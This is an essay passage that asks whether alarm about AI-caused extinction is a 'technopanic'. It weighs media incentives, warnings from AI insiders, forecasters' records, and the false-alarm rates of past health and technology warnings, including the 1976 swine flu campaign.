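Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley make the fullest case that talk of extinction is a technology panic in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). They argue that the letters of 2023 turned an extreme idea into a mainstream talking point. They list signs of panic in writing: religious language about the end times, references to films such as *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of their costs. They fear that frightened lawmakers will stifle useful inventions. In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt cites a Guardian journalist who reported that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best-case scenarios.

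There is an incentive to frighten readers, and it can lead to false reports like the drone story. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also claim that existential risk gets most of the attention while other risks are played down. In the 27-country count, which covers the period they wrote about, fewer than 3% of AI articles mentioned existential risk. The signs of panic they describe also don't separate true warnings from false ones very well, since the Montreal Protocol put sweeping international controls on an industry and was justified.

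One reply is that this alarm comes from people who build the technology as well as from outsiders. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction". In most of Orben's cases, the people worried about radio or comics didn't make them. Companies have more often denied that their products were dangerous, and Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some recruited scientists to cast doubt on evidence of harm. An admission by insiders therefore deserves some weight, despite the suspicion that AI companies use it as marketing.

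Insiders' fear of AI doesn't prove that the danger is real, because builders can be wrong about their own work. The biologists who called for a pause on recombinant DNA in 1974 were insiders, and the outbreaks they feared did not happen. The insiders' fear of AI may also not be independent of the outside campaign. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a passage quoted by Freethink that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, the builders and the campaigners are partly repeating the same arguments, and their agreement is weaker evidence of danger.

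Another reply is that people who call a reaction a "panic" are already assuming an answer to how dangerous the technology is. *Moral panic and gaming disorder*, a study of attitudes to video games in South Korea, describes moral panic as a concept for explaining "excessive reactions", and judging a reaction excessive requires an estimate of the danger. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a technopanic more broadly, as any intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They also concede that the label doesn't mean the technology is harmless. The reaction of September 2026 fits their definition, as does the reaction to CFCs, which did damage the ozone layer.

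This reply is sound but limited. Without using the word "panic", critics can still show that a particular story is false or that a particular law would cost too much. The same objection applies to accusing the critics of "denial", since that word assumes the danger is real.

Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, suggests looking at the forecasters' records. He argues that the people who now warn of catastrophe have been right about AI's progress for ten years, while those who called it a hoax have repeatedly been wrong. That is a better test than how a warning spreads, and it gives good reason to take the first group's forecasts of AI's abilities seriously. It is weaker evidence about extinction, a separate prediction that nobody has a record of getting right. Bregman's two groups also leave out people who expect very capable AI and think humans can control it.

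### Which alarms to count

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the AI warnings in a long line of failed predictions of doom. After the First World War a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. The argument relies on a base rate, the share of similar warnings that turned out to be false, and if most of them did, the next one probably will too.

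The rate depends heavily on which warnings count as similar. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators had acted on a danger that didn't exist. They agreed with that claim in only four: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, warnings about the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a crop disease. They classed 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. The other 24 did not meet their definition for other reasons, for example because no government had regulated anything.

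| Cases counted | False alarms | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur: publicised warnings about health and technology, 1948–1971 | 13 | 31 | 42% |
| Hansen and Tickner: all alleged cases of needless regulation | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Hansen and Tickner: only cases classed as real or false | 4 | 32 | 13% |

Both lists are reasonable, but they use different criteria. Mazur asked whether a warning was true, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether a government had regulated a danger that scientists were later confident did not exist. Hansen and Tickner therefore left out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because it led to no regulation. This makes their rate too low as an estimate of how often warnings are wrong.

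The lists even differ on events they share. In 1959 Americans stopped buying cranberries because of a weedkiller that might cause cancer. The review of Mazur's book calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it undecided.

Neither list includes a warning of human extinction. Any count of extinction warnings alone would show a false-alarm rate of 100% so far, because nobody would be left to record a true one. Mueller's examples show that eminent people have been far too sure of disaster, but they can't show that the danger was small. A world that faced a one in five chance of nuclear war and escaped it would have the same history as a world that was never at risk.

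A high rate of false alarms also doesn't settle how to respond to the next alarm. In 1976 President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate all Americans against a swine flu that never spread. Some people died because of the programme, and Mazur points out that false alarms also leave regulators with less credibility when the next danger comes. But the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented losses of that size, the spending would have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% to 3.5%, ignoring inflation and the vaccine's side effects. Officials could therefore have been right to act on a warning that would prove false more than nine times in ten. A long pause in AI development would cost far more than $135 million, so the same calculation might give a different answer. It would require estimates of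 the danger and the cost, which can't be obtained by counting views or headlines.
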